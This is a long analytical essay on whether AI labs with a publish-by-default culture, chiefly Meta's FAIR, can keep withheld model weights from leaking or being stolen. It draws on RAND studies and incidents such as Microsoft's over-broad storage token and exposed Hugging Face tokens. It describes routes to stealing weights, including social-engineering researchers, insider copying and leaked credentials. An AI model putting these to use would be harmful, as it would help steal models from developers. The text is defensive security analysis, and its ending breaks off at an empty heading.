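# Whether a publish-by-default research culture can keep a withheld model secure

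## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have a publish-by-default culture, meaning that they release papers, code and trained models unless someone gives a reason not to. Sometimes such a developer withholds a model because it is commercially valuable or because outsiders could do harm with it. Critics doubt that an organisation used to publishing can keep that model to itself. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what the developer has to protect and how anyone would know that it had failed.

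### Model weights and why one copy is enough

A current AI model is a very large network of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in that network until its outputs fit the data, and the finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focused a security study on weights because they condense everything that goes into training: computing power, data and the techniques the developer worked out. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model from a copied file costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

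The person with the copy still needs hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta has published, needs eight high-end graphics processors, at an initial cost of at least $200,000. Most individuals can't afford to buy that hardware, but a company or a state easily can, and others can rent it.

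Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a company can monitor for misuse of a model on its own servers, but not of a copy on someone else's machine. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, since the new holder can remove the refusals with a little further training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the main benefits of open models also come from letting anyone inspect and change the weights. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked whether a stolen model loses its value once a better one appears. Nevo thought it might, for a country trying to stay ahead economically. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after it is outdated.

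### Forms of withholding

In the strictest form of withholding, only the developer's staff may use the model, but the model file still needs protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about models in internal use, argues that security at the leading companies falls short of what their most advanced internal models require.

A developer can also keep the file on its own servers and let outsiders query the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the developer can then monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that outside parties had API access and that it distributed the weights to nobody except its partner Microsoft. So more than one company may have the file of a "withheld" model. Queries can also reveal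 information about the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, that researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI models through ordinary API access. Experts disagreed widely about how far that method could go.

Under gated access, only approved applicants may download the weights, and they do so under a licence. Meta released its first LLaMA language model this way in 2023, and someone then put the file online. The idea still has supporters, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day reserve some weights for verified recipients. But every approved applicant holds a complete copy of the file, so the developer depends on the licence and on each applicant's security.

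### A laboratory built to publish

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) is an example of a publish-by-default culture. The company, then called Facebook, set it up in late 2013 as Facebook AI Research. Competition for researchers was fierce, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, went to the NeurIPS conference himself to recruit, according to Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023). Yann LeCun, the first director, told The Next Web (2020) that he had an almost free hand in organising the laboratory. He made open research central to it, and by 2020 FAIR published almost all its work and released most of its code. The laboratory had ties to universities from the start, and LeCun also holds a part-time professorship at New York University, according to his Meta profile, *Yann LeCun*.

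Five years in, Facebook described the practice as publishing "early and often" and releasing code, data sets and tools "where possible". The best-known tool is PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. It began with a handful of FAIR researchers and within two years had users at Google, Microsoft and Tesla. FAIR also released fastText, a text classifier that covers 157 languages; FAISS, a library for finding similar items in large collections; and Detectron, which locates objects in images. It released trained models as well as code for fairseq, its translation toolkit.

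FAIR's researchers had scientific reasons for publishing openly. In 2014 a group at the Université de Montréal proposed generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. At first the method worked only on toy problems. From 2015 FAIR published a series of papers that made it work on realistic images, and other groups built on those papers without having to negotiate access. Facebook concluded that working in the open speeds up progress for everyone. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, added in the 2023 anniversary piece that aiming to share work openly helps hold it to a high standard. FAIR's openness was also part of what had drawn her to the laboratory.

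These anniversary accounts, which a company wrote about itself, are good evidence of what FAIR stood for and why people joined, but weak evidence of how those people behave when a manager tells them to keep something secret. The phrase "where possible" already allowed exceptions in 2018, and Meta tightened its review of FAIR's publications in 2025.

### The four claims

Critics find four weaknesses in an organisation of this kind.

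- Its staff expect to publish. People who joined in order to share their work may resist a decision to withhold it, or break secrecy outright.
- Many people inside can reach the files. Each of them could copy the weights, and an attacker who takes over any one of their accounts could do the same.
- Outside academics receive copies. The weights then sit on university machines that the developer does not control.
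- Researchers often change employer. They leave with what they know, and sometimes with documents or files.

Lack of practice may make all of these worse. RAND left models with public weights out of its 2024 study, since there is no point in guarding a copy of a file that anyone can download. A laboratory that has released most of its models has therefore had little reason to learn how to guard one.

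But closed companies also have broad access, partners, departing employees and staff with doubts. Nevo said that no developer can know that all its employees are committed to keeping a model secure. The critics need to show not only that these weaknesses exist but that a habit of publishing makes them worse.

### Ways of losing a model

A developer has exclusive use of a model as long as nobody else has the weights or an equivalent. It can lose that exclusivity through a leak, in which someone who was allowed to have the weights discloses them, or through theft, in which someone who was not allowed to have them takes them. Accidental exposure is an unintended leak, as when an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the internet. This is common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 study's finding that more than 11 percent of reported American data breaches involved unintentional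 disclosure by the organisation itself.

Unlike all of these, independent reproduction is not a security failure. Outsiders train a comparable model from published methods without touching the original file, so securing the server cannot prevent it. They need computing power, data and skill, but the computing power required falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a given model two years later takes an eighth of the original computation.

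A laboratory that publishes its methods may well help a rival produce an equally good model sooner. If that happens, the laboratory has lost its exclusivity, but critics still have not shown that a file leaked.

### Weights and know-how

The rival in that case would be using algorithmic insights, the subject of the 2026 RAND report. These are techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a network design, a way of cleaning data or a method of further training after the main run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that such insights are much harder to contain than weights, partly because of their physical form.

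A model's weights are a single large file, running to terabytes for the leading models, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A developer can also confine the file to a few servers. RAND grades protection on five levels, from a system that can stop amateurs to one that might plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. From the second level upwards, weights are kept off laptops. Most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file, so the developer can have staff work through an interface that makes copying difficult.

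An insight such as a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the engineers who devised it, and a thief needs only one of these. How exposed it is depends on its complexity, how many staff need it for their work, where they have recorded it and whether outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves. Even an important insight can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

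Weights and insights also differ in how a thief can use them. A stolen weight file provides a working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight is of little direct use to someone without chips, data and engineers. But a well-equipped rival can apply the insight to every model it trains afterwards.

Weights and insights are different assets, so a developer can protect them to different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that holds its weights at the fourth level, which should stop most routine operations by state hackers, and its insights at the second, which should stop opportunistic professionals. By the same logic, a laboratory could publish its methods and let its researchers talk freely at conferences while keeping its weights on secure servers. Much of the criticism of open cultures concerns the flow of ideas, but ideas can flow freely without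 anyone having copied the weights.

The separation is not complete, though. Anyone who obtains the weights can learn something from them about the techniques behind the model. The RAND report also lists elicitation as a threat, meaning seemingly innocent conversation that an adversary steers towards secrets. In its assessment, the open habits of AI research make its practitioners more receptive to this. Such conversations will usually reveal ideas, but they could also help a thief by revealing who administers the server.

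Both RAND studies rest largely on expert judgement. The first drew on interviews with 32 people, and the second on a workshop and follow-up with 20. They describe how a developer might lose weights or insights and which defences would help, but they do not measure whether open laboratories lose more than closed ones.

### Thefts that nobody notices

That comparison would require a count of losses on each side, and the count is unreliable because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that experts link to Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in the updates of a widely used network-management program. About 18,000 organisations downloaded it. The intruders singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and the security firm FireEye, and by Nevo's account had some 14 months of undetected access. What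 they took is still not fully known. An AI developer has a better chance of noticing a theft because weight files are large, but only if someone is monitoring what leaves the network.

A clean record may be weak evidence that a model is well protected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a badly protected model has a 50 percent chance of being stolen over some period, and that the public learns of one theft in five. The chance of a publicly known theft is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, so a badly protected model will have a clean record 90 percent of the time. A perfectly protected model will always have one. A clean record therefore favours good protection over bad by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, which should hardly change anyone's mind. This result depends on the rate of discovery. If someone posts the weights on a public website, discovery is close to certain, and with the same 50 percent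 chance of loss the ratio becomes 2 to 1. "No known leak" is thus fair evidence that nobody has published the weights, but very weak evidence that nobody has stolen them.

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nevo told Rodriguez that neither worried him much as a security matter, because both companies had handed out the weights quite freely and had not treated them as critical to protect. These cases are therefore better evidence about loosely held models than about a laboratory that has decided to hold one tightly.

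A loss therefore supports the critics when the developer was seriously trying to keep the model and one of the four weaknesses explains how it got out. If secretive laboratories lose models in the same way and about as often, openness is probably not the cause. A clean record is stronger evidence of security when outsiders know how many people could read the weights, whether anyone monitored large transfers, and whether hired testers had tried and failed to take the file.

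## Do researchers who expect to publish resist or break secrecy?

FAIR attracted researchers partly because they could publish there. When a laboratory like that withholds a model, it takes away some of what drew them. Some could leave, and someone who believes in openness could leak the model on principle. Someone with no practice at keeping secrets could accidentally reveal one in a talk or over dinner.

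These reactions do different kinds of damage. A leak on principle gives outsiders the weights. Careless talk mostly reveals algorithmic insights, though it can also help a thief reach the weights. When a researcher resigns, the developer loses some know-how along with the researcher, but it doesn't lose control of the weights unless the researcher copied them. So even many resignations do not show that anyone is about to leak a model.

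### Leaking on principle

Every large laboratory employs some people who disagree with its release policy. A laboratory that recruited believers in open science probably employs more of them, and a few may feel strongly enough to release a withheld model themselves. The developer needs everyone with access to comply, because one person can leak the model.

Small differences in individual willingness to leak can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people can copy the weights and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them on principle in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If a culture of openness triples the individual chance to 0.3 percent, the chance of a leak rises to about 26 percent. If the laboratory then allows only ten people to copy the weights, it falls to about 3 percent. Nobody knows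 the real individual chance, and if it is a hundred times smaller, tripling it hardly matters. But a developer can offset a good deal of disagreement with secrecy by restricting access.

No employee of an open-leaning developer is publicly documented to have leaked withheld weights out of a belief in openness. The 2024 "miqu" leak of a model from the French company Mistral came from a customer's employee. A leaker who believed in openness would presumably post the file in public, where people would notice it, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence here than it would be for espionage. It is still inconclusive, because an anonymous poster may never be identified and open-leaning developers have not withheld many models.

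One reason for the lack of cases may be that a leak does not give researchers what they want from publishing. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that industrial scientists need to publish because a product may be twenty years away and they "have to score something sooner", which they do with conference papers and citations. Someone who leaks a model gets no credit if they do it anonymously and is likely to lose their job if they do it openly. Researchers also usually earn credit for a paper about the method, not for the weights. A leak therefore appeals only to people who care more about public access than about their own careers, probably a much smaller group than those who resent having a paper blocked.

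Researchers who believe in openness can also accept exceptions. LeCun, one of the best-known advocates of openness, accepts that a company that wants to keep its competitive advantage will at some point stop publishing as work moves from basic research towards an application. He also accepts that a laboratory could set a higher bar for publishing because of safety or geopolitical concerns, though he thinks this would slow the laboratory down.

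Known insider cases show a range of motives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention disgruntled employees seeking revenge and ideological employees serving a cause, and they take their examples from espionage. Ana Montes, an American defence intelligence analyst, spied because of her political views. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for money. In 2023 the American authorities arrested Navy sailors for passing information to China in return for bribes. These cases are illustrations, so we can't infer from them which motive is most common. But all these people worked for organisations with strict secrecy rules, and Montes's ideology had nothing to do with open science, so an organisation can have an ideological insider without having a publishing culture.

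RAND's framework puts insiders on the third of its five levels of attacker, alongside criminal syndicates. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. A developer whose defences reach only the second level should therefore not count on stopping a determined researcher, whether its culture is open or closed. Defences at the second level do include protected channels for whistleblowers, which would give employees a legitimate way to object to a decision.

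Staff with strong objections may protest or resign instead of leaking, as recent events at Google show. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three current employees and one former employee of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter against the deal. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, argued against it internally for months, tried to win over the chief scientist and then resigned. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, publicly attacked the contract, and a group in London started a union drive.

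Nolan reports no leak of a model in the Google case, but that is only partly reassuring. People who oppose military use have little reason to give the weights to everyone, including other armies, while for people who believe in openness, releasing the model is the goal.

### Careless talk

Staff who intend to keep a secret may still give it away out of habit. This was a leading worry at the May 2025 workshop behind RAND's 2026 report. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed separately. They rated how feasible various attacks would be for five grades of attacker. In discussion, they consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning methods that target people instead of computers, such as bribery, seduction or planting a job candidate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name casual conversation, conference presentations and social occasions as major risks, and warn that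 technical controls alone cannot deal with them.

Researchers may not recognise which technical details the company wants to protect and which they may publish. An engineer at a secretive company can simply say nothing about work, but a researcher at a laboratory that publishes most of what it does has to remember mid-conversation which details are secret. This is harder at poster sessions and conference dinners, where people are less guarded. Draft papers, slides and grant applications may also describe a protected technique, and the security team may not be monitoring these extra copies.

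Talk of this kind can help an attacker reach the weights through social engineering, which means persuading an employee to do something that helps the attack. For example, an attacker might learn at a conference who runs the laboratory's servers, write to that person as a would-be collaborator with enough real detail to sound convincing, and get them to enter their password on a fake page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that researchers who value collaboration may be more open to requests that look like professional interest. AI systems are also complicated enough that there is always a plausible reason to ask a technical question. Remote work adds to the danger because employees can't ask a colleague in person whether she really sent an email.

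The workshop's experts thought social engineering was feasible even for the weakest grade of attacker. This is roughly one person with limited security expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. But a password alone may not be enough, because the attacker still has to find a server that holds the weights and get a very large file out without anyone noticing.

Of the workshop's twenty experts, four specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. Their backgrounds influenced their answers. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofing and shielded facilities essential against hostile states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The experts' backgrounds may also partly explain why they ranked human intelligence so highly. They were also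 assessing the loss of insights, not of weights. The workshop gives good reasons to expect careless talk at a publish-by-default laboratory, but no estimate of how often it happens or how often it leads to the loss of a model.

Some of the remedies are easy to introduce. From the second level, RAND's benchmark includes training in operational security, which teaches staff to notice when they are giving something away. The fourth level adds reviews of publications, rules about social media and strict policies on international travel. By the fifth, the benchmark includes living quarters on site. The experts argued most about measures that would harm productivity and culture, though neither side denied the harm or the need for strong security. Such measures are especially hard on researchers who rely on conferences for recognition. Teaching them to spot a suspicious question will upset few people,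 but restricting what they may publish or where they may travel could make them look for another job.

### Leaving

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared different job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists, because comparing salaries across scientists is misleading if the ablest get both more freedom and more money. Companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. For a scientist who accepted less money in order to publish, losing that right amounts to a pay cut, so we should expect the employer to pay more or lose people. However, biologists choosing their first job in industry may not be a good guide to AI researchers today.

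LeCun goes further. He told Manyika that a company will struggle to hire a "self-respecting scientist" if it forbids them to discuss their work, and that this is why famously secretive companies find it hard to build top-level AI research groups. His former laboratory, Meta's FAIR, had already had a dispute over limits on publishing. In 2025 Meta added a further review that FAIR's papers had to pass before publication. Two people told The Information about the review, and six said some researchers saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. Two of the people said the changes bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as chief scientist.

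On 19 November LeCun told staff in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun reportedly leaving Meta to launch new AI startup* lists the stricter publication rules among the possible reasons, along with a shift of power towards product teams and political tension with Meta's leadership. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links his thoughts of stepping down in September partly to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. When LeCun announced his departure, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that he had not said publicly whether the turmoil at Meta played a part.

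The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the account LeCun later gave to the Financial Times. He objected to a new reporting structure that put him under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, who in his view had no research experience. He also thought that large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were committed to them. He said staying had become "politically difficult". The publication review is not among these reasons. Several sources agree that the review upset people at FAIR, but it is conjecture that it contributed to LeCun's departure. The parting was not entirely hostile, since Meta planned to work with his company.

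Other departures from FAIR are just as hard to interpret. More than half of the people who wrote the original Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). This was about two years before the extra review, so researchers were leaving even when they could publish freely. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" because Meta preferred commercially focused teams. Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, so those departures were involuntary.

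Google DeepMind provides more direct evidence. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which retells the same report, says managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others. They were wary of anything that revealed sensitive information about Gemini or made it look worse than its competitors. They also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some staff left directly because of the rules. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research.

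Here people did name the publication rules as their reason, but ITdaily gives no number, and those who mind a rule most are the most likely to talk to a newspaper about it. When Nolan asked staff about a larger wave of departures in 2026, none of the explanations he reports concerned publishing. They said that cash-rich rivals were poaching people, that researchers were frustrated at falling behind, and that some wanted shares in companies about to go public. Staff also complained of burnout, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. DeepMind had been paying some people large bonuses to stay.

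John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, moved to the AI developer Anthropic, as did two of his AlphaFold colleagues. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely publishes work on AI capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic does publish other research, and Jumper may be free to publish in his new job, but his move is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that secretive companies can't attract top researchers. Some top researchers seem to value money and the chance to work on the best models more than the freedom to publish.

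A resignation may make a withheld model safer. If the strongest opponents of secrecy leave, those who stay are likely to mind it less, and those who left lose their access. The risky period is the weeks before a resignation, when a resentful employee can still log in. RAND's experts also rated former employees as a risk that even the weakest attackers could exploit, partly because of what they remember, and the benchmark calls for formal exit procedures from the second level.

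Some unhappy staff did break confidence by talking to reporters. Much of what outsiders know about the disputes at FAIR and DeepMind comes from anonymous current and former employees. They described internal rules and quarrels, and none of the articles about these disputes reports that anyone handed over weights. Telling a journalist about a policy is very different from copying a model, and journalists find such sources at secretive companies too. Still, a laboratory that imposes an unpopular rule should expect outsiders to hear about it.

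### Secrecy among academic scientists

Researchers with an academic background are less open than the critics' argument assumes. In 2002 Eric Campbell and colleagues published a survey of American geneticists in the medical journal *JAMA*. Many had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper and been refused. The geneticists depended on publishing, but those who had withheld something often said that supplying it took too much effort, or that they wanted to protect their own or a junior colleague's chance to publish more from it.

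That shows such people can keep a secret, but they may still resent having one imposed on them. The geneticists had already published their results and received the credit. A researcher whose company blocks a paper has to give up credit for the work, perhaps for good.

Researchers in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology already accept limits on what they share. Wasil and colleagues examined these fields, which combine formal policies with a general expectation that individual scientists will be careful. They consider these arrangements imperfect but more mature than those in AI. Among other things, they propose that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they had an idea first, which would partly answer the career objection, although researchers would not gain citations in the meantime.

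Researchers' response to secrecy may also depend on the reason for it. The reported restrictions at FAIR and DeepMind largely served commercial ends, and one former DeepMind scientist complained that the company had come to care more about the product and less about "research for the public good". Researchers who share that view might accept secrecy more readily for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but neither dispute shows whether they would.

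## How do broad internal access and public release tools expose a withheld model?

Staff who accept a decision to withhold a model can still expose it by accident, for instance by typing a password into a fake login page or publishing the wrong link. This risk grows with the number of people who can copy the file. A laboratory that publishes also has tools for moving files from its own storage to the public, and a mistake with one of these can expose a withheld file.

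### How risk grows with the number of people

Suppose N people can copy the weights, and each independently has the same chance p per year of leaking them or losing control of their account to an attacker. The chance that all N get through a year without either happening is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly chance of at least one leak or account takeover is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here p covers bribery, carelessness and stolen passwords as well as leaks on principle. With an invented value of 0.1 percent, 1,000 people give a yearly risk of about 63 percent and 50 people about 5 percent. Other values of p change the answer a great deal:

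| People who can copy the weights | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 2.5% | 22.1% | 91.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly N times p, so halving the number of people halves the risk. When the risk is high, halving the number of people reduces it by less than half. At p = 0.1 percent, going from 1,000 people to 500 lowers the risk from 63 to 39 percent. Withholding the model for three years instead of one raises the risk from 5 to about 14 percent with 50 people, and from 63 to 95 percent with 1,000.

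This risk model is crude, partly because it treats everyone with access as equally likely to cause a loss. An administrator who can copy any file on the servers is a better target than a researcher who logs in once a month. Suppose that each year, ten administrators each have a 5 percent chance of causing a loss and 990 other people each have a 0.01 percent chance. The total yearly risk is about 46 percent. Removing 950 of the low-risk people lowers it only to about 40 percent. In this example, protecting the ten administrators would reduce the risk far more than cutting the access list by 95 percent.

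The chances are not independent either, since colleagues use the same software and office network. In the extreme case, if each of 1,000 people's 0.1 percent chance came entirely from one flaw that would expose them all together, the yearly risk of losing the model would be 0.1 percent, not 63 percent. The formula therefore overstates the risk when people's chances rise and fall together. But it leaves out losses that have little to do with the number of people, such as those from a storage folder open to the internet.

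Monitoring lowers p, the chance that any one person with access leaks the model. If it stops 19 attempts in 20, 1,000 monitored people pose no more risk than 50 unmonitored ones. N, the number of people with access, counts only those who can copy the model file, not those who can only query the model through an interface.

### Evidence of broad access at Meta

Three episodes at Meta suggest that many of its staff could access sensitive material, or that the company had trouble controlling where it went. The episodes involved user data and internal documents, not model weights.

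In 2021 privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising and business product team wrote an internal memo about the difficulty of complying with new privacy laws. VICE's *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data* made it public in April 2022. The engineers wrote that the company had "built systems with open borders" and attributed the outcome to "open systems and open culture". According to The Quint's *Leaked Document Reveals Facebook Doesn’t Know Where Users’ Data Goes*, they admitted that Facebook lacked adequate control over how its systems used data. 9to5Mac explains that Facebook stored its own data about users together with third-party data and sensitive data, which made any single piece hard to control.

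A Facebook spokesperson denied that the company was breaking the rules. That denial concerned legal compliance and left open whether data moved freely inside the company. An advertising team wrote the memo, not a team publishing research, and the "open culture" it described was a habit of sharing data between internal systems. If model weights spread the same way, nobody could say how many copies existed or how many people could access one. But a weights file is easier to trace than personal details mixed into many databases.

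Also in 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of documents that she had copied from the company's internal network before anyone stopped her. Documents are much easier to take than weights, however, because an employee can photograph a screen. Her motive, to expose what she saw as harm to the public, also had little to do with open science.

New America's *Meta's Missteps*, which draws on leaked internal documents, reports that employees discussing harm to users often blamed a culture of reacting to crises instead of preventing them. Removing people from an access list before anything goes wrong is also preventive work, so a company that doesn't reward such work may leave old permissions in place.

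The third episode is a 2025 lawsuit against Meta by Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. CyberScoop reports that he alleges an internal security test soon after he joined in September 2021 found about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers with unrestricted access to user data. According to the complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, they could move or steal the data "without detection or audit trail". Baig says he warned WhatsApp's leaders in October 2022 of six critical failures, including that the company had no inventory of the user data it held.

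Meta dismissed Baig less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. Baig calls the dismissal retaliation. Meta strongly denies his allegations. It says they are distorted claims from an employee it dismissed for poor performance, according to BOOM's *Former WhatsApp Security Chief Sues Meta Over Alleged Data Access Flaw*.

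With 1,500 people and p = 0.1 percent, the formula gives a yearly risk of 78 percent. The alleged lack of an audit trail matters at least as much as the headcount, because a company that keeps no record of copying can't use monitoring to lower p. Even if Baig is right about user data, Meta may treat weights differently. Engineers who run a messaging service may need user data to fix faults, but few of them would have a reason to access an unreleased language model.

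### Meta's rules for unreleased weights

In July 2023 Meta signed the White House Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies that includes protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Meta gave more detail in a document for the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* dates the document to 20 October.

In that document, Meta committed to treating the unreleased weights of its frontier models as core intellectual property. It would limit access to "those whose job function requires" it and run a programme to detect insider threats, as it does for its most valuable trade secrets. Staff would work with the weights in a secure environment to reduce the risk of "unapproved release".

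These measures would lower both N and p. But the rule about job functions doesn't limit how many people can have access, so if 1,000 people need the file to train, test and run a model, all 1,000 may have it. The undertaking also covers only frontier systems as the White House Commitments define them, so a smaller model that Meta withheld might not qualify.

Meta went further in a 2025 framework for dangerous models, described in Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. If a model posed a high risk, Meta would limit internal access and not release it until the risk had been reduced to moderate. If the risk were critical, Meta would stop development and allow access only to "a small number of experts". It would also protect the model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves room to weigh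 security against cost. Because the framework sorts models by the harm they could do, a model withheld only for commercial reasons might not get the strictest protection.

Both documents describe Meta's intentions but don't measure what its staff can do. Baig alleges in his lawsuit that access to user data stayed wide despite a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. If he is right, even a legally binding order did not ensure good practice, and a voluntary promise might be less effective.

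### A link that opened too much

A release tool can expose private files even when nobody intends harm or steals a password. Researchers in Microsoft's AI division accidentally exposed files this way in July 2020, when they shared image-recognition models through GitHub, a website for publishing code. They gave readers a link to download the models from Microsoft's cloud storage.

The link contained a token, a signed piece of text that grants certain rights to anyone who has it. Whoever creates such a token chooses which files it opens, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that this token opened the entire storage account instead of just the models. It allowed visitors to delete and overwrite files as well as read them. It was due to expire in October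 2021, but someone extended it to 2051 a day after the expiry date.

Besides the public models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and Microsoft disabled the token two days after Wiz reported it. By then the link had been on a public page for almost three years.

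Administrators had little chance of noticing the token. Researchers can create this kind of token on their own computers, so the storage service keeps no record of it, and Wiz says the account would still have looked completely private on inspection. An audit of the staff with access would have missed the problem. Microsoft's system for scanning its public code for exposed secrets did detect the link, but the company wrongly classed the finding as a false alarm (Microsoft, 2023).

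The two companies describe the damage differently. Microsoft said the incident exposed no customer data, put no other internal services at risk and involved only information from two former employees' workstations. Wiz stressed the passwords to Microsoft services and the hundreds of people whose messages were in the backups. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits when such incidents look serious, while Microsoft benefits when they look minor. Neither company disputes the basic mistake, and The Record reported that Microsoft confirmed the 38-terabyte figure.

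Neither company reported an unreleased model among the files, but if the researchers had kept a withheld model in the same account, anyone who followed the link could have copied it. Thirty-eight terabytes is enough space for several very large models.

The incident supports the critics in one respect, because the researchers created the link to publish something. A laboratory that never releases models does not need public download links, though it can have other accidents. But the private files were exposed partly because the researchers kept them in the same account as the public ones. Wiz concluded that a separate account for the public files could have limited the damage.

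### Passwords in published code

Many open developers publish their models through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and data sets. The site hosted more than 500,000 models by late 2023. Users can also keep models private, so a laboratory might store its withheld and released models on the same site.

Programs log in to the site with access tokens, which work like passwords. Developers sometimes write a token into their code for convenience. If they publish the code and forget to remove the token, anyone who finds it can use their account.

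Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the security company Lasso searched for exposed tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. These gave the researchers access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of the users whose tokens they found, 655 could change files, including 77 who could do so in organisations' repositories. The researchers gained full control over the repositories of Meta's Llama 2 and two other well-known open models, Bloom and Pythia. To prove it, they created a test repository under Meta's name.

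Permission to change files mainly endangers the people who download a model, because an attacker could replace it with a harmful version. Meta had already released the Llama 2 weights, so it lost no secret when strangers gained control of that repository. For a withheld model, permission to read private files is the greater danger. Lanyado says that the tokens gave access to more than ten thousand private models, and that the team downloaded one belonging to Microsoft. The team used an older kind of token that Hugging Face had retired but that still allowed reading.

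Of the incidents in this section, that download comes closest to what the critics fear, because outsiders obtained a company's private model using a credential that someone had left in public. But Lasso sells security products, and Lanyado does not say what the private models were. Many may have been experiments or minor variants of little value to their owners.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that Hugging Face said none of the exposed tokens were still valid. Hugging Face also closed the loophole for the older tokens.

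If 50 employees can read a private model and one of them publishes a token, anyone who finds the token can also copy the model. People who publish code every week have more opportunities to make this mistake than people who never publish. But the search also found tokens from VMware, a business software company, so the problem is not limited to AI laboratories with open cultures. A fair comparison would measure exposed tokens relative to the amount of code each organisation publishes.

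### Breaches of the hosting platform

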